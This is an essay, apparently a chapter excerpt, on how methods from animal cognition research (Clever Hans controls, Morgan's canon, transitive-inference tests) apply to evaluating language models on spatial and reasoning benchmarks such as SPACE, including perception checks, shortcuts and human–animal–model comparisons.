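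Any test of one ability also demands others. To retrace a route from SPACE's first-person video, a model has to recognise the paintings, judge how the camera moved, keep track of dozens of frames, follow the answer format, and issue movements that bring it to the goal. Failure at any of these can produce the same score of zero as forgetting the route. Voudouris and colleagues recommend varying the test conditions systematically to find out which demand caused the failure.

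### SPACE's compatibility checks

Ramakrishnan and colleagues recognised this problem and tried to rule out one version of it. They use the term "ecological compatibility" for whether a model can take in the inputs a test gives it. To check this, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4V simple multiple-choice questions about the pictures and text grids from the main tasks. They reasoned that if a model could answer these questions but failed the task, it must have understood the input and lacked the spatial ability.

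The checks covered two tasks. In the water level task, which Piaget designed for children, the model receives a picture of a partly filled container and has to choose which of four pictures shows the water correctly after the container tilts. In the selective attention task, it has to find every copy of a target among other icons or characters in a grid.

The table compares GPT-4o's average on each check with its score on the corresponding task. The route retracing scores are SPL out of 100, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

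| Input | What the check covered | Check | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object arrays, images | Which objects there are, and which is further left or higher | 92.4 | Perspective taking: 26.5 |
| Object arrays, text | The same | 97.4 | Perspective taking: 55.5 |
| Map views, images | Grid size, open squares, obstacles, landmarks | 79.9 | Route retracing: 23.6 |
| Map views, text | The same | 90.9 | Route retracing: 27.5 |
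| Single first-person frames | Which painting is in view, and where | 92.6 | Route retracing: 6.6 |
| Pairs of first-person frames | How the camera moved | 59.3 | Route retracing: 6.6 |
| Water containers | Whether there is water, and how the container turned | 64.0 | Water level: 59.0 |
| Icon grids | Number of icons, number of different icons, grid size | 77.2 | Selective attention: 70.2 |
| Character grids | The same, with characters | 99.8 | Selective attention: 98.8 |

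Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the average on every check is much higher than the score on the corresponding task, and that the failures are therefore most likely spatial. But the difference is small for the water level task (five points) and for selective attention (seven points with icons, one with characters). The spatial explanation holds much better for some tasks than for others.

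### Where the inference works

The inference is strongest for perspective taking, particularly in the text version. The grid gives the exact position of every object, and GPT-4o read it almost perfectly but still got 44.5% of the perspective questions wrong. Most of those errors must have happened after the model read the grid.

The image version is a little less clear, because the check only tested rough positions. GPT-4o was right about which of two objects was further left 89.8% of the time, and about which was higher 87.7% of the time. A perspective question involves two comparisons of each kind. If the errors are independent, the model would get all four right about 62% of the time:

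0.898² × 0.877² ≈ 0.62

In the grid example with the objects 7, 2 and 1, knowing the rough directions is enough to rule out two of the four options. If that is typical, a model that could imagine the new viewpoint but had only this rough information would guess between two options 62% of the time, and among four the rest of the time:

0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41

GPT-4o's actual score of 26.5% is barely above chance. That suggests it wasn't imagining the viewpoint successfully, even from rough positions.

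For the map versions of route retracing, there is decent evidence that misreading the maps didn't cause the failures. GPT-4o's lowest score on the map-reading check was 30.4%, on the grid-size question with map pictures, but every view in the navigation tasks has the same size, so this probably mattered little. GPT-4V read the maps slightly better than GPT-4o in both formats and still navigated worse, so map reading doesn't explain the difference between the two models. But the check involved one view at a time and didn't test whether a model could tell how far the window had moved between views.

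### First-person routes and tilted containers

The inference is weak for first-person routes. GPT-4o could recognise a painting in a single frame, but when it received two consecutive frames it named the movement between them correctly only 59.3% of the time. The options were moving forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. Suppose a route has 20 movements and the model's judgements are independent. The probability of getting them all right is

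0.593²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. A model with an excellent memory for routes would get lost almost every time if this was how it had to learn them.

Judgements about real frames aren't independent. Some movements are easy to recognise, such as walking towards a painting, and others are hard, such as turning in front of a blank wall, so errors tend to cluster in the same stretches. Errors also repeat if a model always mistakes right turns for left ones. In a longer sequence, a model might use a later frame to correct an early mistake, and it can sometimes navigate by landmarks without knowing every movement. The calculation therefore gives too low a figure for a real 20-step route, though the probability of getting every movement right can't exceed 59.3% if that is the average accuracy per movement.

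The models' input was harder than these pairs of frames, because the researchers dropped every second frame from the walkthroughs. GPT-4o's score of 6.6 is about what one would expect if it had trouble following the camera, whether or not it could have remembered the route. Following the camera is arguably a spatial ability too, in which case the model did fail spatially, but the score is still poor evidence about whether it can build or use a cognitive map.

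The water level check has a different weakness. GPT-4o correctly estimated how far a container had turned only 38.7% of the time, but this may not explain its errors on the task. The answer pictures already show the tilted container, so a solver who knows that water stays level may not need the angle. The check's average also includes whether there is any water in the container, which GPT-4o always got right and which has little to do with the difficulty of the task. A more relevant question would be whether the water surface in a picture is level, but that is almost the same as the task. It becomes harder to say that only the task measures the named ability as the check gets closer to what the task requires.

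For selective attention, the checks point to the opposite of the general conclusion. GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly with characters on both the check and the task, and worse with icons on both. It could evidently do the search, so its errors with icons probably came from misreading the pictures.

Seven of SPACE's ten small-scale tasks, including mental rotation and judgement of line orientation, had no perception check. In the line orientation task, the model has to match the angle between two lines to a pair of reference lines. A perception check would make little sense there, since perceiving the angle is the ability the task measures. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also didn't run the checks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they can't rule out misreading as the reason for its failures.

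### Finding out what went wrong

A perfect score on a check rules out only misreading. A model that then fails the task may lack spatial ability, or it may have misunderstood the instructions or used the controls badly. For example, the map prompts for route retracing have no "stop" option, which could make a model fail even if it understood the map perfectly, and no multiple-choice question about the map would reveal this problem.

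The water maze's visible-platform trials are a better control because they keep every demand of the task except remembering where the platform is. Researchers could add similar trials to SPACE by starting a model in sight of the goal and having it walk there with the same commands and scoring. If it failed, there would be little point in testing its memory for routes. These trials would also give the model some practice with the controls without teaching it the route. SPACE gave the models a detailed prompt but no worked examples or practice, whereas rats and children usually get time to learn how an apparatus works.

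Testers have to choose practice tasks carefully, because too much of the wrong kind can teach the ability being tested. A model that has practised on hundreds of mental rotation problems may pass with a method that works only on those shapes. Practice with the answer format or the movement commands carries less of that risk.

Another improvement is to match the checks to individual failures. SPACE compares averages, which can't show whether a model misread the pictures on which it failed. *Do You See Me* (2025) pairs a perception question with a reasoning question about the same image. In one example, the model counts seven dots in a part of a diagram that has four, and it makes the same mistake when answering the reasoning question. That is much better evidence than an average that perception caused this failure. It would be best to ask the two questions in separate sessions, since answering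 the first might help the model with the second.

Researchers can also supply a correct transcription of the picture, as Rodríguez Salgado did with the character grids from which the two Claude models solved most of *MazeBench*'s mazes. SPACE's text versions of its memory tasks do something similar, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them closely matched to the image versions. In the original Corsi block-tapping task, an examiner taps a series of blocks and the participant repeats the sequence. In SPACE's version, models receive a series of views in which one block at a time changes colour, then choose the correct sequence from four options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.5% with images and 97.5% with text. On a task of adding two grids of coloured dots, it scored 48.0% with images and 91.5% with text. The model remembered and combined the positions very well when it received them as text,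 although the image scores alone might have suggested poor spatial memory.

Transcribing a picture into text can remove too much of the task, though. If the transcription turns a perspective question into a subtraction, a better score doesn't show that the model could have imagined the viewpoint. Supplying the picture as well keeps part of the original format, but the model can still answer from the transcription alone.

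Changing the interface helps with demands that a transcription doesn't affect, such as memory and control. *CheeseBench*'s large swings between settings and the coarse steering in Animal-AI are reasons to do this. If a model fails with several reasonable interfaces, it is less likely that any one of them is at fault. But a researcher who tries ten interfaces and reports only the best score will overstate what the model can do, because some of the difference between the scores is luck. The researcher should choose the interface using practice items and then report the score on new ones.

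Reading the model's written reasoning may also help. *Lost in Perception* (2026) sorts errors on physics and geometry problems into misreadings, such as taking the wrong number from a diagram, and faulty reasoning, such as using the wrong formula. A misread number can produce a wrong answer even if every later step is correct. This method is useful only when the model writes out enough of its work, and the written steps may not fully reflect how it reached the answer.

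### Where models failed in late 2026

The models in SPACE's checks are from 2024 or earlier, but stronger models still make perceptual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Each question targets a single ability, which makes it easier to tell why a model got it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols.

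The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Such errors add up in animal tasks with many steps. If a model reads each view correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one view on about 46% of 20-view routes, despite its high average on a perception check.

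The 73% figure describes errors on this exam and can't be applied directly to other tests, because it depends on how many of the questions involve pictures and how hard they are. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives a lower figure for a different set of questions. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture doesn't directly show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Reasoning errors played a notable part only in questions about unfamiliar viewpoints, and the most common of these errors were mistakes about lines of sight. This fits the evidence from SPACE that reading the picture is only part of the problem in perspective taking.

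These percentages depend on how errors are categorized. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* counts mistakes about which way something is facing as perceptual, while SPACE treats judging the orientation of lines as a spatial ability. The same kind of error could therefore count as the test's fault in one study and as a failure of the tested ability in another. Before testing an ability, researchers need to decide which demands are part of it.

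In a test of social perspective taking, a subject has to know where someone is looking before it can work out what they see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes are turned to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered three times that the person was looking towards the viewer. *HumanSightBench* cautions that its design doesn't prove that perception causes such errors. Still, a model that makes this mistake could fail a picture version of the chimpanzees' food competition even if it understood that rivals take whatever food they can see. A researcher could check by asking the model in a separate session which way the rival is looking, then repeating the test with that information supplied.

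## When a success does not show the ability

Clever Hans, a German horse, passed arithmetic tests without being able to count. He answered by tapping a hoof, and also seemed to read and tell the time. People first suspected a trick by his owner, von Osten. But Hans could answer when von Osten was away, and according to Mitchell, an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. Von Osten's absence ruled out secret signals from him, but not signals that any questioner might give without knowing it.

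In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes two controls that showed the horse needed a questioner who knew the answer. The first was to use questioners who didn't know it. When Pfungst held up number cards that only Hans could see, Hans tapped the right number on 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know both. Hans got three of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. The second control was to alternate trials in which the questioner did and didn't know the answer, so tiredness couldn't explain the failures.

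In the second control, large blinders hid the questioner from the horse. Hans answered correctly on two of the 35 trials (6%) in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. On another 56 trials he wore the blinders but could still see the questioner, and he got 89% right, so discomfort from the blinders doesn't explain the failures.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had misled several observers. Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked on 39 of 108 trials, and the horse got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see. This put Hans's score on the "unseen" trials at about 53%, which would have seemed to rule out visual cues.

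Pfungst found the cue. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without realising it, and Hans stopped. By making these movements on purpose, Pfungst could make Hans tap any number he liked without asking a question.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now called Morgan's canon: researchers shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the canon), but most people read the rule as a preference for simpler explanations.

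One objection is that simplicity depends on what one counts. An explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour that leaves out human-like causal learning may involve fewer mental processes but more evolutionary changes, because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives.

Favouring associative explanations can also bias the evidence used to justify favouring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that researchers should favour associative learning because so many species have it. But if researchers credit associative learning whenever another explanation fits equally well, it will look more widespread than it is.

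Morgan's canon is even harder to apply to language models. Morgan argued that higher faculties are rarer because they evolve from lower ones, and this argument has no obvious counterpart for a program trained on text. It's also unclear which faculties are lower for a model, since some models can do trigonometry but misjudge which way a person in a picture is facing. The best reason to suspect a shortcut is evidence that models use it, and that explanation needs testing too. Pfungst's explanation was convincing because the horse's score fell sharply when he removed the cue.

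### Shortcuts open to a language model

Most obviously, an AI system can pass a test without the ability being tested by reproducing an answer from its training data, a problem known as contamination, or by piecing one together from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Classic animal experiments are especially vulnerable to these shortcuts because textbooks describe both the procedure and the correct choice.

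Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested how far GPT-3 and later OpenAI models depended on familiar material. In one of the original puzzles, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "pqrs" in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell made new versions with a reordered alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well on these as on the originals, but the models did much worse. Those models are now old, but the method would work equally well on new ones.

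Answer options can contain cues too, such as the negative distance in one of SPACE's questions. A tester can also give away answers during a conversation, which is closer to the Clever Hans case. If the tester asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, a model can improve its score by changing its answer whenever it is asked. Sending the same scripted reply after every answer would prevent this.

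A model can also calculate an answer that people are supposed to reach in another way. For example, it may subtract two angles in a perspective-taking task or search a maze in words. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The same is true of the rule about heads and barriers that could explain the chimpanzees' choices.

### Five principles from animal research

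Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, propose five principles for testing language models:

1. Design controls as an opponent of your own theory would. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose and hadn't learned to match.
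2. Vary the materials. Pigeons in a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but used a general rule when there were as many as 768.
3. Study the kinds of failure as well as the number.
4. Separate behaviour from mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on. Researchers call this "functional teaching" because it looks like teaching, whether or not the adults have any idea of what the pups know.
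5. Adapt the test to the subject, so that it doesn't fail for irrelevant reasons.

### Why animal researchers test B against D

Rane and colleagues applied these principles to transitive inference, which means working out that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. An experimenter can't explain a ranking to a pigeon, so the pigeon gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, and so on, and then has to choose between two items it has never seen together.

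A test of transitive inference needs at least five items. With three, choosing A always brings food and choosing C never does, so a pigeon can prefer A to C without combining what it learned from the two training pairs. With four, the two inner items are neighbours, so the pigeon has already seen them together. With five, the inner items B and D form a new pair. Each is the right choice in one of its training pairs and the wrong choice in the other, so their direct reward histories are roughly equal. Allen reports in *Transitive inference in animals* that rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B.

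In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) trained honey bees on five odours and controlled exactly how often each one came with sugar. The bees showed no preference between odours B and D in any of the three experiments. The BD test can therefore detect a subject that relies only on how often each item has brought a reward.

But a slightly more elaborate associative account, value transfer theory, predicts that animals will choose B without any inference. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that, under this theory, an item gains some value from a rewarded item next to it. B appears next to A, which always brings food, while D appears next to C, which brings food in only one of its two pairs.

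Allen describes a test of this theory in which pigeons learned only two separate pairs, AB and CD. Choosing A always brought food, choosing C did so half the time, and choosing B or D never did. Nothing in this training ranked B above D, yet the pigeons tended to choose B.

Value transfer doesn't fully explain success on transitive inference tasks. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) used seven items, A to G, and began with a block of trials on F and G alone. This gave F a long history of reward, which should have disrupted learning of the full order if the subjects had relied on rewards. Both monkeys and people learned the order anyway.

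Allen suggests testing C against E in a series of seven, because the items next to them have equivalent reward histories. Value could still spread from A to B and then to C, but this is less plausible. The longer series also takes more training. Two species of jay needed hundreds of exposures to learn the neighbouring pairs.

### GPT-4o's results

Rane and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in two experiments. In the first, a prompt listed the six neighbouring pairs from a series of seven items, and the model had to say which item in a pair was bigger. They asked about all 21 possible pairs. The items were animal names in true order of size, animal names in reverse order, or random strings of characters. Half of the conditions used the words "bigger than" and half used the symbol ">".

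The second experiment was closer to the animal procedure. GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told in the next message whether its choice was correct. It received ten trials on each of six neighbouring pairs and learned each pair within three to five trials. Then it had to choose between words it hadn't seen together. Rane and colleagues repeated this ten times with different pairings of the words.

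| Task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| A against C, simple question | 100% |
| B against D, simple question | 100% |
| Animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Words learned from feedback | 40% |

Chance was 50%. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability to make transitive inferences.

The reversed list was a useful control because GPT-4o could have answered questions about the true order from what it already knew about animals. Its lower score on the reversed list suggests that this knowledge interfered with the information in the prompt.

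The 92% for random strings looks like good evidence of inference, because the model couldn't have known their order beforehand. But a solver could do nearly as well without inferring anything. It could look up the six pairs in the prompt. It could also answer another nine that include the first or last item, because the first is bigger in its only listed pair and the last is smaller in its only one. Guessing on the remaining six would give an average score of

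(6 + 9 + 3) / 21 ≈ 86%

Separate scores for the six inner pairs would be much more informative.

The 40% is also hard to interpret. The feedback taught GPT-4o which word to choose in each pair, but nothing indicated that the words formed a ranking. Allen points out that an experimenter could reward A over B, B over C and C over D, and then reward D over A, which would make a ranking impossible. Failing to assume a ranking is therefore not a logical error. Animals that choose B do seem to generalise as if there were a ranking, so the result still shows a difference between them and GPT-4o in this setup. Telling the model that the words have a fixed order would test whether it could then make the inference.

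Rane and colleagues write that the test pairs in the second experiment excluded items near the ends, but they also report pairs up to six places apart. In a series of seven, only the first and last items are that far apart. If the test did include end items, GPT-4o failed even on pairs that it could have answered by remembering which word had always been correct.

### The symbolic distance effect

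The pattern of errors can give some idea of how a subject solves the task. People and many animals do better when two items are further apart in the series, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, all four hens beat chance on B against E, but only two did on B against D and only one on C against E.

We would expect this if the subject remembers each item's approximate position on a line. Suppose neighbouring items are one unit apart and each remembered position has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The subject would then put neighbours in the wrong order about 24% of the time, items two places apart 8% of the time, and items four places apart 0.2% of the time.

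Reasoning from one pair to the next has the opposite effect, because a longer chain has more places to go wrong. If each link has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting a whole chain right is

two links: 0.95² ≈ 90%
six links: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both patterns in the same forty people, who learned an order of seven items from feedback. The participants were more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the order when tested on those items, but less accurate and slower on such pairs when they had to reason about new items from relations shown on the screen.

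Language models mostly did the same. They were more accurate on distant pairs when ranking familiar things, such as countries by population, and less accurate on distant pairs when working out people's heights from statements in the prompt. Fifteen of 18 models showed both effects. When the models could reason in writing, 18 of 19 wrote more for distant pairs in the height task. Russin and colleagues also interfered with small networks they had trained, and found that the two methods depended on different mechanisms.

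Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers only on pairs of neighbouring items. When the order of the items stayed the same throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights, ranked new pairs correctly and showed the distance effect. When the order changed every time and the networks had to read it from their context, they learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. These networks failed on new inner pairs but did better than chance on pairs with an end item.

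This strategy can produce a distance effect without any inference, because distant pairs are more likely to include an end item. In a series of seven, an end item appears in two of the five pairs that are two places apart, two of the three that are four places apart, and every pair that is further apart. A solver that gets the pairs with an end item right and guesses on the rest would score 70% at a distance of two, 83% at four and 100% at five or six.

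GPT-4o's accuracy also rose with distance in all six conditions of Rane and colleagues' first experiment, possibly because the model relied on end items. The distance effect is therefore better evidence of a stored order when researchers measure it only on inner pairs, as in the study of hens. A decline with distance, like the one Russin and colleagues found, is harder to explain away because relying on end items would make accuracy rise.

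Even a real distance effect doesn't show that a subject reasons. Allen describes a simple neural network that learned only by correcting its errors, yet chose B over D and showed the effect. The effect suggests that the subject has something like a graded ranking, and the animals, like the network, may have nothing more.

Strong models may make too few errors to show a pattern in accuracy. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, instead measured confidence as the gap between the network's internal scores for the right and wrong answers. This gap grew with the distance between items even when accuracy had stopped improving. The items lay roughly in order along a line in the network's internal representation. Singh didn't alter that line to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence that the network used it is only correlational.

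### Correct grids and unintended rules

Mitchell proposes six principles that overlap with those of Rane and colleagues. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test alternative explanations, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and analyse failures, including negative results. She illustrates the point about mechanisms with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each focus on a basic idea, such as horizontal and vertical. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

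Mitchell's group gave the puzzles to people and to three models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that didn't fit the examples, or one that fitted them but missed the intended idea. On one puzzle, o3 gave a wrong rule that happened to produce the right grid.

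Part of the problem came from translating the puzzles into text. The models received each colour as a number, and on the same puzzle Google's Gemini based its rule on numerical properties of those codes, which people who saw colours couldn't have done. The rule produced a wrong grid here, but a similar rule might produce the right grid on another puzzle, and the score wouldn't show how the model had reached it.

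A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Mitchell replies that the rules nearly always matched the grids, even when both were wrong. This makes it less likely that the models invented unrelated explanations, but a model could still produce a grid another way and then describe the result. Testing the model on a new grid where its stated rule and the intended rule give different answers would provide stronger evidence.

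### Controls for a translated task and what they cost

**Changing surface features** tests whether a model is recalling a published item. For a maze, the researcher could change the layout, the symbols and the story while keeping the difficulty the same. The main drawback is that the new version may be harder for an unrelated reason, so researchers need to test people on it too, as Lewis and Mitchell did. New items also stop being new once they are published, and keeping them private makes it harder for other researchers to check the work. This control doesn't rule out calculation, which works just as well on a new layout.

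**Unsolvable versions** test whether a model is following a habit that happens to give the right answer. The pigeon experiment with separate AB and CD pairs is easy to adapt. The researcher tells the model that A ranks above B and C above D, then asks whether B or D ranks higher. A model that keeps choosing B is using something other than the stated order. The question needs a "cannot tell" option, but this hints that some items have no answer, so a cautious model may choose it too often. The researcher therefore needs extra trials in which solvable items offer the same option, and has to report both how often the model picks an answer on unsolvable items and how often it chooses "cannot tell" on solvable ones.

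**Removing the input** tests whether a model can find the answer from the question or the answer options alone. The researcher withholds the picture or video and changes nothing else, much as Pfungst left out the question. This is usually the easiest control to run because it reuses the same items, but there must be enough items. With four options, random guessing on 100 questions gives 25% with a standard error of about 4 points, so a score of 35% would be suspicious. With only 30 questions, as in SPACE's map sketching task, the standard error is about 8 points and 35% could easily be luck. A high score without the input shows that the items are faulty, but not that the model ignores the input when it has it.

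Error analysis helps distinguish between methods that produce similar scores, such as remembering an order and reasoning through a chain. It requires errors, and a model that is right 97% of the time makes only about three per 100 questions. Harder questions produce more errors but may introduce new demands. Confidence scores like Singh's don't require errors, but many commercial models don't provide the data needed to calculate them. Researchers can read the explanations of almost any model, but this takes a lot of time and they have to judge which rules count as the intended one.

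## What the scores can be compared with and what they predict

Ramakrishnan and colleagues had no animal scores to compare with when they stated that the models of 2024 fall short of animals, so they were relying on expectations from other experiments. An animal could attempt only two of the five large-scale tasks in this form, the interactive ones of route retracing and shortcut discovery. The other three require responses such as choosing between four lists of distances, which a rat can't do.

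The human scores come from 29 people aged 20 to 50, who received the multiple-choice questions as files and sent back their answers. The researchers left out the interactive tasks because these required meeting participants in person, which they weren't equipped to do. They divided the questions among the participants, told them not to use pen and paper, and pooled the answers. Each published human score therefore describes the group and doesn't show how much individuals differed. The 96.6% score for map sketching from first-person video matches 28 correct answers out of 29, so each person may have answered only one such question.

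A larger sample would probably not change the main result for people. Their lead over GPT-4o on perspective taking with images, for example, is too wide for the choice of participants to explain. But GPT-4o slightly outscored people at finding target characters in a text grid (98.8% to 96.0%), so even the comparison with people depends on the task.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also warn against judging models by analogy with biological minds. They note that a model that wins a mathematics olympiad may lack the other abilities of a human winner. Likewise, a model that gets lost on a route a rat could learn isn't necessarily worse than a rat at anything else.

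### What a fair comparison has to match

Comparing animals with each other is already difficult. In a 2018 survey, Lea and Osthaus compared dogs with wolves, cats, horses, dolphins and hyenas, and concluded that dogs performed similarly. Discussing this survey, Mercado suspects that the tests are too crude to detect differences between species, and notes that dogs may differ from each other, by breed, age or upbringing, as much as they differ from other species.

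*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends giving AI systems and people the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools when comparing them. In comparisons with animals, practice, the number of attempts and motivation also matter.

| Condition | Animals and people | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | People can read them, but a rat has to work out the task | Easy to match with people. Withholding them only partly matches a rat, because the model may have read about the task |
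| Practice | Tolman's rats made five full runs before the test | Researchers can provide practice runs, but not a lifetime of walking around |
| Attempts | Each attempt can teach the subject something | Researchers can start afresh each time or keep earlier attempts in the context |
| Tools | Researchers can take away pen and paper | Researchers can take away a calculator, but written reasoning still works like scratch paper |
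| Motivation | Hunger, cold water, payment | No known equivalent. Researchers can vary the prompt and see whether the score changes |

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a model solves a maze on 30% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A rat that succeeds on 83% of its fifth trials has probably learned from the first four, whereas the model can score 83% without learning anything, and someone has to pick out its successful attempt.

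Researchers can equalise practice more easily between models than between people. Sühr and colleagues point out that training every model on the test task before comparing them reduces the advantage of a model that saw similar tasks earlier.

### When the same score means different things

Even if all of these conditions matched, a test might not measure the same ability in both subjects. Sühr and colleagues compare the problem to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

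They describe the relationship between a test item and the ability behind it with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on the item, ξ is the subject's ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, α is a constant and ε is random noise. A test has measurement invariance if subjects with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

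This can fail in a test of perspective taking. Suppose people with ability ξ score 25 + 10ξ on average, so those with an ability of 5 average 75. A model that subtracts angles might also score 75, regardless of how well it can imagine another viewpoint. For that model, α is 75 and λ is zero, so its score, unlike a person's, gives no information about its perspective taking.

Researchers can check for this by estimating λ once from many people's answers and once from many models' answers. That requires a sensible sample of models, which is hard to define. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of these are based on a few originals, so, like rats from the same litter, they are not independent subjects.

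Sühr and colleagues propose AI-specific tests to measure traits that usefully distinguish models from each other, including some traits that may have no human equivalent. This is a good long-term aim, but no replacement for the existing tests is ready. Researchers haven't agreed whether a model should count as one individual or as a population, since its answers vary so much with the prompt. Comparing a model's performance with people's can still be useful without claiming that the two share a trait, as Sühr and colleagues accept. For example, someone deciding whether to rely on a model for directions would want to know how much better people are at giving them.

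Sühr and colleagues also argue that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which limits the defence that benchmarks drive progress by showing which methods work better. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. People and language models, however, have learned from very different things, so a person who beats a model at one spatial task may lose to it at another.

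### People as the yardstick

Burnell and colleagues instead propose measuring AI systems against people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test each with several kinds of private task. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. SPACE pools its human scores, so they can't provide such a percentage.

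The best argument for this approach is that human abilities are an obvious reference point for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, which is what Burnell and colleagues want to do. They judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so the model that subtracts angles would get full credit for perspective taking. That is reasonable if the percentile describes how well the system does on these tasks, but the problem of measurement invariance arises again if the percentile is meant to describe how much of a human faculty the system has.

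The framework also recommends testing a system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. This makes it harder to test people and machines under equal conditions. Burnell and colleagues admit that this approach resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, so they don't test this hypothesis.

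### Which environment a test should represent

In 1993, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth argued that animal researchers were too interested in "other species doing things that people do". She called this the anthropocentric programme. Her alternative was the ecological programme, in which researchers study the problems that matter in a species' own life and try to explain the abilities that evolved to solve them. For example, some chickadees hide food and have to find it later, so a test of their memory for places measures an ability they depend on. In 2024, Welklin and colleagues reported that food-caching chickadees with better spatial ability tended to live longer.

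Mercado thinks Shettleworth's programme has taught researchers little about how cognition works. He argues that it still sorts behaviour into human categories such as memory and attention, and that it underestimates the effect of individual experience, through which bonobos, for example, have learned to understand spoken English.

The ecological approach is harder to apply to a language model than to an animal, because the environment that shaped the model differs from the one it works in. A chickadee has to find hidden food, as its ancestors did, so its two environments are broadly similar. A language model learns mostly from text, images and video, but may then be used to fix software or control a robot.

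Tests that represent the training data are most useful for explaining why some tasks are easier for a model than others. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCoy and others, which found that language models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. From this, an experimenter could predict that a maze in an unusual notation might be hard for a model even if its layout was simple.

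Tests that represent the settings in which people use a model are a better basis for deciding whether to use it. Route retracing matters for a robot that delivers parcels but probably not for a program that edits contracts. The rat's habitat has no special relevance to that decision, but it is relevant if the aim is to compare a model with rats or to find out whether it can handle a problem far from its usual work. Mercado's case for artificial tests also applies to machines, because tests limited to current uses would miss abilities that nobody has thought to use.

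Some of the researchers who worked on Animal-AI and related tests now emphasise usefulness over resemblance to people. In an August 2026 article in *Science*, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke and their co-authors propose judging an AI system by whether it suits a particular role, whether working with it helps people, and whether its wider effects are good for society (summarised in CHIA, University of Cambridge, *Beyond the Turing Test*, 2026).

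### Capability profiles for work

Hernández-Orallo and Cheke also helped to develop a method for matching AI systems to jobs. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with the example of a high jumper in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. An athlete's 85% success rate doesn't help much in predicting her future jumps unless we also know the height of the bar. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height.

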